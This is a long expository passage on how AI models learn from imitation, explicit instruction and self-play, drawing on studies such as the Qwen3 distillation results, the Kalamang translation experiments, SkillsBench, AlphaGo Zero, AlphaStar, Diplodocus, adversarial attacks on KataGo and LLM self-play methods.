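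where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher (the prompt is left out). The sum is large when the student writes tokens that the teacher considers unlikely, so the student learns what its teacher would do after the student's own mistakes. A human author isn't available to comment on millions of half-finished answers, but a teacher model is.

On-policy distillation also gives feedback on every token, unlike RL on final answers. In 2025, the "Qwen3 Technical Report" from Alibaba compared the two methods on a model with 8 billion weights that had already trained on a teacher's transcripts. RL raised the model's score on the same competition from 55% to 67.6% and took about 18,000 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. The student still scored lower than the larger Qwen3 models, and the hours don't include the processor time used to train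 a teacher.

A student taught by many specialists, as DeepSeek-V4 was, can surpass each of them in breadth, as the models in the fictional world surpassed each expert. A student can also surpass a single weaker teacher at the task being taught. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers, including wrong ones, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 did far better than its teacher on language tasks, and with an adjusted training method it came close to GPT-3.5. It had already learned to do the tasks in pretraining, and the weaker model's answers mainly showed it which task to do.

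Distillation can therefore pass an advanced ability to other models with little compute, but some model has to acquire that ability first. R1 got much of its skill at long reasoning from RL, so the models distilled from it benefited from trial and error without doing any themselves. This supports Sutton's remark that developers could copy an experienced agent instead of training each one from scratch.

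### Which limits are real

A learner can surpass everyone it imitates if they make different mistakes, if they know different things, or if nobody has yet combined the facts they know.

Shared mistakes limit how far an imitator can surpass the people it copies, and lowering the temperature makes them worse. If 45% of players fall for the same trap and only 35% find the right move, a faithful copy is right 35% of the time, while a copy that always picks the most likely move is never right. More data from the same players can't fix this, but better data from the few who know the right move can, and so can a check that doesn't depend on people's opinions, such as the result of the game.

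Imitation is also limited by which situations the demonstrators visited, though this limit is less exact. Most chess positions after about the fifteenth move are new, but the models still played reasonable moves in them because they resembled positions in the data. The kart at the edge of the track and Mario pressed against an obstacle were too different from anything recorded. How different a situation can be before the learner fails depends on the network and the task, and no current theory predicts it. A learner can find out by acting, as DAgger's learners did. But DAgger also needs someone who knows the right answer, and where nobody does, the learner can learn only from the consequences of its actions. AlphaGo, for example, started from human games but gained most of its strength by playing against itself.

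Chess could also show whether imitation alone ever leads to discovery. Researchers could train a model on games by players below a set rating, then ask a large group of those players to vote on the best move in new positions. If the model only removes mistakes that vary from player to player, it should play about as well as the vote. If it played clearly better, especially in positions where most of the players made the same mistake, it would have discovered something the explanations so far can't account for.

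## How much a model can be taught by explicit instruction

Someone who knows how to do a task can often both demonstrate and explain it. A machine that could learn from the explanation would not need thousands of recorded demonstrations or its own trial and error. Much AI research in the 1970s and 1980s was based on this hope.

### Expert systems and Cyc

To build an expert system, a programmer called a knowledge engineer interviewed a specialist about real cases, turned the answers into if-then rules and ran the program on new cases. When the specialist disagreed with a result, they looked for the rule at fault and changed it or added another. MYCIN, a Stanford program for choosing antibiotics, had several hundred such rules. One rule classified a round, gram-positive organism that grew in chains as probable streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.7.

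MYCIN did well within its field. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge treatments for ten meningitis patients. The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members.

Getting the rules was the slow part. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. An engineer had to interview an expert for months to draw out rules that the expert used but had never stated, and faster computers didn't shorten the interviews. The work continued once the program was running. XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each order at the Digital Equipment Corporation, grew from several hundred rules to more than 10,000 during the 1980s, and its staff had to keep rewriting them as the products changed.

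Some failures happened because a rule was missing. In 1984 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The patient might die of cholera before the drug killed the bacteria. Once somebody noticed a gap like this, an engineer could fix it by adding a rule.

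Brittle rules were harder to repair, because they worked in the cases the expert had in mind but failed in others. Douglas Lenat, another AI researcher, liked to describe a skin-disease program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles. Its rule about reddish-brown spots worked for people, but nobody had thought to add that the patient must be a person. An engineer can add that condition, but no expert can list everything they take for granted.

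Lenat concluded that programs needed common sense to fall back on, and in 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write it down. By the late 2010s his staff had spent well over 1,000 person-years on it and entered more than 20 million statements in a formal language. These statements could be brittle too. In one early story, a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had a rule that people have no electrical parts, but it treated "Fred while shaving" as including the razor, so it asked whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. Lenat had expected Cyc to eventually learn the rest by reading, but decades later people were still entering knowledge by hand.

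Language models pick up a good deal of common sense from text before anyone instructs them, so a user can state a rule in ordinary words and leave out the obvious conditions. This removes much of the brittleness, but it doesn't show how much a model learns from the rule itself.

### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used the linguist Eline Visser's 500-page grammar of Kalamang to test whether a language model could learn to translate a language it had not been trained on. They put long extracts from the grammar into the model's input, along with a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 pairs of translated sentences. They scored translations by chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference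 translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model, Claude 2, scored 45.8 into Kalamang and 44.7 into English. A person who had studied the same materials scored 57.0 and 51.6.

Visser's grammar contains over 1,000 translated examples as well as explanations of the rules, so a model that learned the language from it may not have learned from the explanations. In one example, *bal* means "dog", *sor* means "fish", and the ending *-at* marks the fish as the thing eaten. A model could learn this from a few translated sentences without using any of Visser's explanations.

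Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, therefore separated the book's translated examples from its explanations and gave each separately to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used a stricter version of the measure that also counts whole words, so their scores aren't comparable with Tanzer's.

| Material in the model's input | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
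|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations make up about four fifths of the book, yet on their own they helped the model less than a word list did. Removing them did not lower scores for translation into English. It lowered them by 3.6 points in the other direction, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since the whole book contains more words than its examples do. The share of the test's words that appeared anywhere in the input predicted the scores well.

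The explanations-only condition is a little unfair, since nobody can translate "fish" without having seen the Kalamang word for it. A better comparison gives the model plenty of vocabulary first. Given the whole book, the word list and about 400 further sentence pairs, the model scored 43.7 into Kalamang and 46.1 into English. When the book was reduced to its sentence pairs, the model scored 40.7 and 46.6. So the explanations may have added as much as 3 points into Kalamang and nothing into English.

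A grammar book's explanations might still help a model answer questions about grammar. Aycock and colleagues asked the model to tell real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words out of order. It did best with the book's examples plus a structured list of the language's features, such as its word order, scoring up to 8 percentage points higher than with the whole book. Linguists had compiled the list, so it was also explicit knowledge, but the model could use it more easily than 80,000 words of prose.

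Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model, but later work has changed the result less than one might expect. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) used RL to train small models to translate with reference materials, with rewards based on chrF. They trained the models on other languages and included Kalamang in the test. With dictionary entries, translated sentences and two passages of grammar, their main model scored 34.6 into Kalamang. When they repeated the training and testing with one kind of material left out each time, it scored 33.2 without the grammar, 27.3 without the sentences and 26.3 without the dictionary.

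This isn't conclusive either. A program chose the two passages by matching strings of characters, a poor way to find the rule a sentence needs, and the model had only 4 billion weights. Šnajdr and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Malik Marmonier and colleagues, in which language models learned something about invented languages from descriptions of their grammar, though they had trouble with complex constructions.

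On five languages unrelated to any in the training data, the untrained model averaged 18 points with the full materials. RL raised this to 27, while fine-tuning on reference translations lowered it to 9. The fine-tuned model had learned the training languages better but had become worse at using a dictionary for a new one. Using reference materials seems to be a skill in itself, which the model learned better here by trial and error than by imitating translations.

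### Playing a game from its manual

Researchers can measure how much a manual helps in a game by counting wins. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) did this with Civilization II, a strategy game in which players found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. David Silver, the second author, now argues for learning from experience.

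At each turn, their program simulated many games from the current position. A neural network picked the sentence of the official manual that seemed most relevant, predicted which of its words described actions and which described the situation, and used them to estimate how good each possible move was. The program learned to connect the text to the game from the game score alone. For example, it learned to link the manual's advice to build cities near rivers with river squares on the map.

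Within the first 100 turns, this program beat the game's built-in opponent in 53.7% of games, while the best version without the manual won 26.1%. When Branavan and colleagues shuffled all the words in the manual, the program won 40.3%. The manual's meaning therefore accounted for about 13 percentage points, or about half of the improvement. The rest most likely came from the larger network used with the manual.

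Nearly all of that benefit came early. A program that used the manual for only the first 50 turns won 53.3% of games, practically the same as one that used it throughout. The manual was for beginners and contained little useful advice about the later game, where the program had to rely on its simulations.

A language model can already interpret the words in a manual, so it doesn't have to learn to connect "river" with rivers. *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting iron and making a stone pickaxe. GPT-4 extracted the rules and advice from the paper that introduced the game. A separate program described the screen in words, and before every move GPT-4 answered nine fixed questions, the last of which was which action to take.

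GPT-4 had no training on Crafter but earned an average reward of 12.3, with each achievement worth roughly one point. DreamerV3, the best RL system at the time, earned 11.7 after a million steps of practice, and human experts earned 14.3. The gap between the two systems was wider on Crafter's official score, which gives more credit for rare achievements: GPT-4 scored 27.3% and DreamerV3 scored 14.5%. Random exploration rarely produces a stone pickaxe because the player must first complete several other steps in the right order, and the paper lists those steps.

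Without the paper, GPT-4's reward fell to 0.5, below the 2.1 earned by random play. With only a list of the actions and their requirements, it earned 8.2. In another test, Wu and colleagues deleted two lines about needing a table to make a wooden pickaxe. GPT-4 failed to make one, tried other things and eventually worked out what was missing, but the delay lowered its reward to 9.4. It also never placed a stone, an easy achievement that random players reach by accident, because the paper didn't describe placing stones as useful.

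An RL agent has since overtaken GPT-4. In 2025 Antoine Dedieu and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an agent on a faster copy of Crafter, also for a million steps, and reported about 67% of the maximum reward, slightly above the human experts. GPT-4's reward of 12.3 was 56% of the maximum. With the paper, GPT-4 quickly reached a level that RL systems needed long practice to approach, but this setup couldn't improve further through play.

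### Written procedures for working agents

Many companies now instruct AI agents through "skills". A skill is a folder that the agent can open while it works, containing a page or more of written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates and reference files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help agents on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and laboratory science. Most of the tasks would take a specialist over an hour, and an automatic test marked each result. The skills came from people with experience in the field, and reviewers rejected any that gave away a task's answer.

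Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7. These figures probably overstate the benefit for ordinary work, because the reviewers had also dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance on these tasks falls substantially when agents must choose which skills to load, and falls further when they must find the right ones among many others.

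The most useful skills contained details that an agent couldn't have guessed, such as the right source of data, a quirk in its format or a script with sensible settings. Short and medium-length instructions raised pass rates by about 20 points, while the longest raised them by only 0.7, although just five tasks had instructions of that length. Skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically by steering the agent towards an elaborate method when a simpler one would have worked. Expert systems had the same trouble with rules that didn't specify when to apply them.

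Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. One session wrote the instructions, and a fresh session then tried the task with them. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0% of tasks without skills, 61.2% with human-written ones and 34.9% with its own. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better with human-written skills, but their own skills lowered their pass rates by more than 11 points each.

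In most of the GPT-5.5 and Gemini runs that the researchers inspected, the second session never opened the skills, so those failures don't show that models can't write down what they know. With Claude, writing the instructions sometimes used up the effort that should have gone into the task. Only some failures came from bad advice. One skill stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres, which made the answer wrong by a factor of 1,000, though the benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept that reading. *SoK* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of the benchmark, self-written skills scored only 1.3 points below no skills. The tasks have changed since then, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

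These agents were told to write the skill without solving the task, so they had no results to learn from, which may also have made their instructions worse. The human authors had done such work before. The experiment would be fairer if each agent first attempted similar tasks, saw which attempts passed and then wrote the skill.

### What people can pass on by correcting an agent

Experts rarely write complete instructions in advance. More often, they correct a draft. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, studied how much an agent can learn from such corrections. Half of their 30 participants were doctoral students who worked with an agent on abstracts for scientific papers. The others had experience in data analysis and worked with an agent on charts for web pages. Each person did 20 tasks, and could send messages, edit the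 draft or the agent's plan, and change the list of criteria for a good result. Some agents turned these corrections into written notes for later tasks, and others had their weights trained on the corrections.

Both kinds of agent improved. An agent with written notes met 85.4% of the criteria for abstracts in its unaided first drafts, compared with 81.7% for an agent that hadn't learned from the person. For charts, the figures were 86.9% and 77.0%.

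The agents learned some of what people wanted much better than the rest. Wang and colleagues counted the criteria that the adapted agent met and an unadapted one missed, and the criteria that the adapted agent missed but the final version, made together with the person, met. The first group made up 94.4% of the combined total for HTML conventions, the technical rules for writing a web page, but only 41.9% to 43.4% for problem framing and for fitting an abstract to its context. These percentages don't measure everything the agents knew about these subjects.

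The two extremes also come from different tasks and different people, which may explain part of the gap, so it's safer to compare within one task. For abstracts, the agents absorbed 70% to 74% of what people wanted in terminology and surface form, still far more than for framing. For charts, they missed at least half of what people taught them about what to highlight and how.

Wang and colleagues think that framing requires judgement about the situation, which is hard to teach with a few examples. Part of the difference may simply be that an HTML convention is the same in every chart, so one correction covers all later ones, whereas advice on how to frame one paper may not apply to the next. Twenty tasks therefore give a model plenty of practice with HTML conventions but very little with framing, even if the expert can explain both well.

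The agents also learned more when they could use everything people did, not just what people told them. In a separate comparison on recorded sessions, agents that learned only from people's messages improved by 1.1 points on abstracts and 1.6 on charts, while agents that learned from everything people did improved by 4.1 and 9.2. Much of the extra information presumably came from edits, which show the agent a better version without explaining it. But people also wrote down criteria and changed plans, which are instructions too, so the comparison doesn't fully separate instruction from other kinds of information.

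### Why particulars are easier to teach than judgement

Instruction worked best in these experiments when the model already had the relevant concepts and lacked only some details. A model that can write web pages needs one sentence to learn which library a user prefers. A model that translates well between other languages already has the concept of a fish, and a dictionary entry gives it the Kalamang word. GPT-4 could plan several steps ahead and needed the Crafter paper only for details such as what a pickaxe requires. GPT-3.5 got the same paper and the same nine questions, but earned a reward of only 3.3.

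Bayes' rule makes the point more exact. Let $h$ be one way of doing the task and $i$ an instruction. After the instruction, the learner should believe that $h$ is what the instructor wants with probability

$$P(h \mid i) = \frac{P(i \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(i \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Suppose a model considers eight date formats equally likely. An instruction that fits only one of them raises that format's probability from one eighth to 1. But if the model can't represent the right method, the method's prior probability $P(h)$ is zero and no instruction can raise it. For this reason, a field such as linear algebra would be hard to learn from a textbook in the input if the model had never encountered anything like it.

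An instruction can also fail because it fits every option equally well. "Frame the problem so that readers see why it matters" is good advice, but a model that frames problems badly can read it as a description of what it already does. Then $P(i \mid h)$, the probability of the instruction $i$ given option $h$, is the same for every $h$, so the instruction doesn't change how probable each option is. An example of a well-framed abstract or a correction to the model's own draft rules out more of the wrong options.

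This would also explain why skills helped least in mathematics, where models already know most of the particulars, and why the weakest model in SkillsBench gained the least. The second-weakest model doesn't fit this pattern, since it gained 16.8 points, slightly more than average. The Kalamang results are harder to explain. Models have read a lot of linguistics and can explain what an object marker is, yet the grammar book's explanations barely improved their translations. Evidently, knowing a concept is not always enough to apply a new rule about it reliably.

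Researchers could find out how much today's strongest models learn from explanations by inventing a language, which the models couldn't have seen in training. Every model would get the same dictionary and translated sentences, but only half would also get the grammar rules. The test sentences would use constructions that the rules cover but the translated sentences don't. If only the models with the rules translated the test sentences correctly, they must have learned the constructions from the rules.

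## What self-play achieves without human examples

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go, which include no advice on how to win. It played against itself for 40 days and became stronger than any earlier player, human or machine. Silver and Hassabis (2017) presented it as a step towards algorithms that need no human input, for problems where human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting that the approach works far beyond games.

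### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to predict moves from human games and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its training as a loop:

1. A neural network takes in the board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
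2. Before each move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows promising moves to a position the search hasn't reached before, gets the network's estimate of that position, and adds it to the record of every move on the way there.
3. The program picks its move according to how often the search visited each option. It plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
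4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimates towards the actual results.
5. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far, it takes over generating games.

At each branch, a simulation follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $Q$ is the move's average result so far, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ is a constant. The second term shrinks as visits to a move accumulate, so the search begins with the network's favourites and then relies more on results.

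In Achi, an early network might give the centre a probability of 20%. If simulations that start there go well, the search might spend 1,200 of its 1,600 visits on the centre, which is 75%. Training then pushes the network's 20% towards 75%, and the next search starts from a better guess. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the loss is

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here $v$ is the network's estimate of the result and $z$ is the actual result. The network's probability for move $a$ is $p_a$, and the search's is $\pi_a$. The second term is the behaviour-cloning loss, with the search as the demonstrator. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned partly by imitating a stronger version of itself, which improved whenever the network did.

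### What the human games were worth

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the program that beat Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that program 100–0. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

The new program also had a better network, so this match doesn't show that human games were useless. When Silver and colleagues trained networks of the old and new designs on the same data, the new design rated about 1,200 points higher on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time.

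AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. But Master also had hand-designed inputs, so even this result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

In the cleanest test, two networks of the same design learned from different data. One learned to predict moves from amateur games played on an internet server, and the other learned by self-play for three days. On professional games, the human-trained network predicted the human move 54.3% of the time and the self-play network 49.0%, yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within a day. Better prediction of human moves therefore did not mean stronger play, at least for a network whose human examples came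 from amateurs.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations nobody had known. It learned ladders, which are long chains of forced captures, only late in its training, even though human beginners are taught them in their first lessons.

Much of the program's strength depended on searching during play. The network trained for 40 days had a rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, slightly below the 2015 AlphaGo that beat the European champion.

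Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then removed the parts specific to Go to create AlphaZero. It overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and the leading program for shogi, or Japanese chess, in under two. The training still took a lot of computation, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero won 28 chess games and drew 72, and in shogi it won 90 and lost 8. Chess programmers complained that Stockfish had played with too little memory and an awkward time limit. In 2018, DeepMind published a fairer match of 1,000 games, in which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

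### Why board games suit self-play

AlphaGo Zero had no human examples, but its programmers did give it explicit instruction. They coded in the rules, including which moves are legal and how to tell who has won. They also built in the facts that the board is a grid and that rotating a position doesn't change its value. The rules made an exact simulator, so the search could look ahead without any risk that a move would have a different effect in the real game.

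That requirement can be relaxed. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero while searching with a model of the game that it had learned from play. It still had to practise on a real game with a definite winner.

A definite winner also lets the learner start from random play. An untrained language model that guesses at answers may never earn a reward, but when two random players finish a game of Go, one of them wins. The learner therefore gets useful information from its first game. Later games stay useful because its opponent is a copy of itself, which is always about as strong as it is.

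Self-play also has a mathematical guarantee in games where two players have exactly opposed interests. Sound self-play methods approach a strategy that, in a balanced game, doesn't lose on average whatever the opponent does, so the training needs no information about human opponents. The guarantee assumes enough memory and computing power, and it doesn't extend to games where players have to cooperate.

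### Why StarCraft needed human games

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. It should suit self-play because it has two opposed players and a clear winner. But a player chooses from about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, makes thousands of these choices in a game and sees only part of the map.

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached StarCraft II's top league in 2019, above 99.8% of ranked players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why they didn't start from random play. If an agent has learned to fight with ground units, its first clumsy attempts at building aircraft will make it lose more often, so reinforcement learning will discourage them long before the agent learns what aircraft are good for.

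AlphaStar therefore used 971,000 recorded human games in three ways. It learned to imitate them before RL began. During RL, it paid a penalty for straying too far from the imitation. And it sometimes earned extra reward for following a sequence of buildings and units taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues tested what each use contributed:

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human games | 149 |
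| Imitation without RL | 936 |
| RL starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for straying | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human games did worse than the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which had a rating of 418. Reinforcement learning that started from imitation scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Most of the gain came from keeping the agent close to human strategies while it practised.

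These tests used one map, one match-up and much less training than the final system, so they don't prove that self-play from scratch would always fail. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a team game of similar complexity, beat professionals without training on human games. But its developers supplied human knowledge in other ways, by hand-designing rewards for intermediate progress, simplifying some rules and limiting the choice of characters.

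AlphaStar's training also had to avoid cycling through the same strategies. As in rock-paper-scissors, strategy A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, so an agent that trains only against its latest copy may forget how to beat older ones. DeepMind kept a league of past versions as opponents and trained "exploiter" agents to look for weaknesses in the main agents.

### Why Diplomacy needed human conventions

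Learning from human games spared the StarCraft agent a search that might have been too long to finish, but a Diplomacy agent can still lack something it needs even after unlimited practice against itself.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players have to cooperate to do well, because their units need support from other players' units. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that there may be endless ways to cooperate, of which people use only a few. For example, agents that invented a language through self-play would almost certainly not invent English.

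The same is true of simpler conventions. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same. If cooperation depends on ten such two-way choices and self-play settles each one arbitrarily, the chance of matching people on all ten is 1 in 1,024. The rules of the game don't determine which choices people made, so searching them can't reveal it. These conventions are a small example of what Collins calls collective knowledge.

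An agent called DORA had learned Diplomacy from scratch. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but in the seven-player game it did well only among copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues kept self-play but changed what each simulated player tries to maximise:

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

Here $u$ is the player's expected score, $\tau$ is a policy that imitates human games, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from that policy. Developers use the same kind of penalty when they train language models on human preferences. In training, the simulated players had different values of $\lambda$, to represent people who follow convention more or less closely. The finished agent, Diplodocus, used a low $\lambda$, so it could depart from human habits to gain an advantage while still predicting that the other players would follow them.

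In a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people, one version of Diplodocus ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games. It averaged 27% of the points. DORA ranked 32nd with 13%, slightly less than the one-seventh of the points each player would get from an equal split. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but it clearly did better than DORA.

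Starting from human data wasn't enough here either. In games among a mixed group of agents, DORA scored 13%, a version that started from human games but then trained through free self-play scored 15%, and Diplodocus scored 28% to 29%. Free self-play gradually erased the human conventions the agent started with. Practising with people might preserve them, but people play far too slowly to supply millions of games.

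### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

Go has no such conventions to learn, and by the late 2010s its best programs seemed too strong for any human to beat. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program that learned by self-play. The adversary practised against a copy of KataGo with frozen weights and eventually won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

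The adversary wasn't good at ordinary Go. In its most effective strategy, it let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group and then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. People can learn this strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and member of the team, used it to win 14 of 15 games in early 2023 without a computer's help.

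KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested that defence and two others. In one, they repeatedly trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced the usual type of network with a transformer, the type used in language models. Some defences stopped the old attack, but newly trained attackers won most of their games against all three, usually with another version of the ring.

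Programs trained by self-play are vulnerable to such attacks because both players have the same blind spots. If neither copy builds or attacks rings, their games contain little evidence of how dangerous rings are, and even after millions of games the program falls short of the perfect strategy that the mathematics describes. Ratings don't reveal this shortfall when the opponents have similar weaknesses.

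This is a serious limit on self-play, but it gives little reason to prefer human data. Ordinary human games rarely contain such large rings, so imitating those games might not have helped. A machine learned the attack by trial and error, playing against KataGo rather than a copy of itself. AlphaStar's exploiters had the same role, but training against attackers didn't make KataGo safe from new ones.

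### Self-play for language models

A language model can also use self-play by writing problems and then solving them. The rules of Go determine who wins a game, but this kind of self-play needs another way to determine which answers are right. Systems described as using "zero data" still start from a model pretrained on human text, so they test whether self-play can add to what the model learned from text.

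Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a Python interpreter as the judge. The model writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs them to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, work out an input that would produce it, or reconstruct the program from examples. The solver earns a reward for being right. For a problem that the solver gets right a fraction $p$ of the time, the problem-writer earns

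$$r = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } 0<p<1 \\ 0 & \text{if } p=0 \text{ or } p=1 \end{cases}$$

The reward is therefore highest for problems that are hard but not impossible. A model with 7 billion weights, already trained on a lot of code, gained about 10 points on average across tests of programming and mathematics. It gained about 15 points on the mathematics tests alone, although it had practised only on code.

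R-Zero, also from 2025, applies the idea to mathematical questions in ordinary language, which a code interpreter cannot check. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The question-writer gets the highest reward when half the answers agree with the majority. A model with 4 billion weights gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests, but the majority answers used for training became less accurate. Chengsong Huang and colleagues estimated that 79% were right in the first round and only 63% in the third.

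The solver's answers may be split because a question is hard or because it is vague. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that language differs from games here, since the question-writer can earn its reward without understanding what makes a question hard. In R-Zero, progress stalled early. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), systems in which one model proposes problems and another solves them tend to improve quickly, then become unstable after a few rounds as the proposed tasks drift towards being trivial or unsolvable.

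SPIRAL avoids the need for people to write tasks by having language models play games whose rules determine the winner, including noughts and crosses and a tiny form of poker. Bo Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on the poker game alone improved a 4-billion-weight model by 8.6% on mathematics and 8.4% on general reasoning. The reason is unclear, but practice may have strengthened habits the model already had from text, such as working through cases. If so, more training on a simple game might soon bring little further improvement.

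Some methods called self-play can't go beyond human data even in principle, because they still define success as imitating it. In SPIN, a model trains against its own previous version to make its answers indistinguishable from human ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that this process provably ends when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human answers.

In 2026 several teams studied why progress in self-play stops. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) used two tasks, one in Python and one in a tiny invented language, in which a proposer writes programs and a solver predicts their output. Without a filter that ran each program before adding it to the training data, training collapsed and didn't recover, whatever rewards the proposer and solver received. If the solver's reward didn't depend on the true answer, checking the proposer's work against the truth could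 even speed up the collapse.

A sound filter still doesn't ensure that the tasks are worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to prove theorems in Lean, the language used by DeepMind's AlphaProof, in which proofs can be checked exactly. They argue that in long runs, models that write problems learn to produce artificially complicated ones that are hard but don't help the solver improve. They therefore had the model grade problems as well as write and solve them, judging how natural each new problem was and whether it would help with a set of target theorems the model hadn't yet proved.

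With this change, self-play took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level at which the paper's best ordinary RL method would have stopped improving. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-weight model had solved more problems than a model almost 100 times larger did with four attempts at each. The small model had practised on problems chosen to lead towards the targets, so this doesn't show that it is better at mathematics in general. The result does suggest that the training methods are partly responsible for plateaus. The system still depended on people for the targets and the proof checker, and on human text to judge which problems are natural.

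The same approach works in other fields where software can check part of the answer. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), one model writes an optimisation problem, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost, in three forms: a description, equations and code that calls a solver. The same model then reconstructs the equations and code from the description alone. The solver can find the best solution to the equations, but it can't check that the description matches them.

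### Whether agents can write useful tasks

In Go, a program can play against a copy of itself, which gives it an opponent of the right strength with no extra effort. For practical work on a computer, somebody has to build tasks that the learner solves some of the time. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *AutoDataBench* whether agents could build such tasks.

Each agent got an existing task and records of six attempts at it by a target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent had 45 minutes to write a new task, with a working environment and an automatic test of the result. The target model then tried the new task six times. The task counted as usable only if the target succeeded between one and four times and a judge found no serious defect, such as a leaked answer or a copy of the original with the names changed. Usable tasks earned up to 1 point for leading the target into the kinds of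 decisions the original had tested.

None of the five agents averaged more than 0.20. They were good at aiming tasks at the target's weaknesses but bad at judging difficulty, and only 14.6% to 25.0% of their tasks fell in the required range. Six attempts is a small sample, but that can't explain the result. A task that the target really solves half the time would fall in the range with probability

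$$1 - \frac{1+6+1}{2^6} = 87.5\%$$

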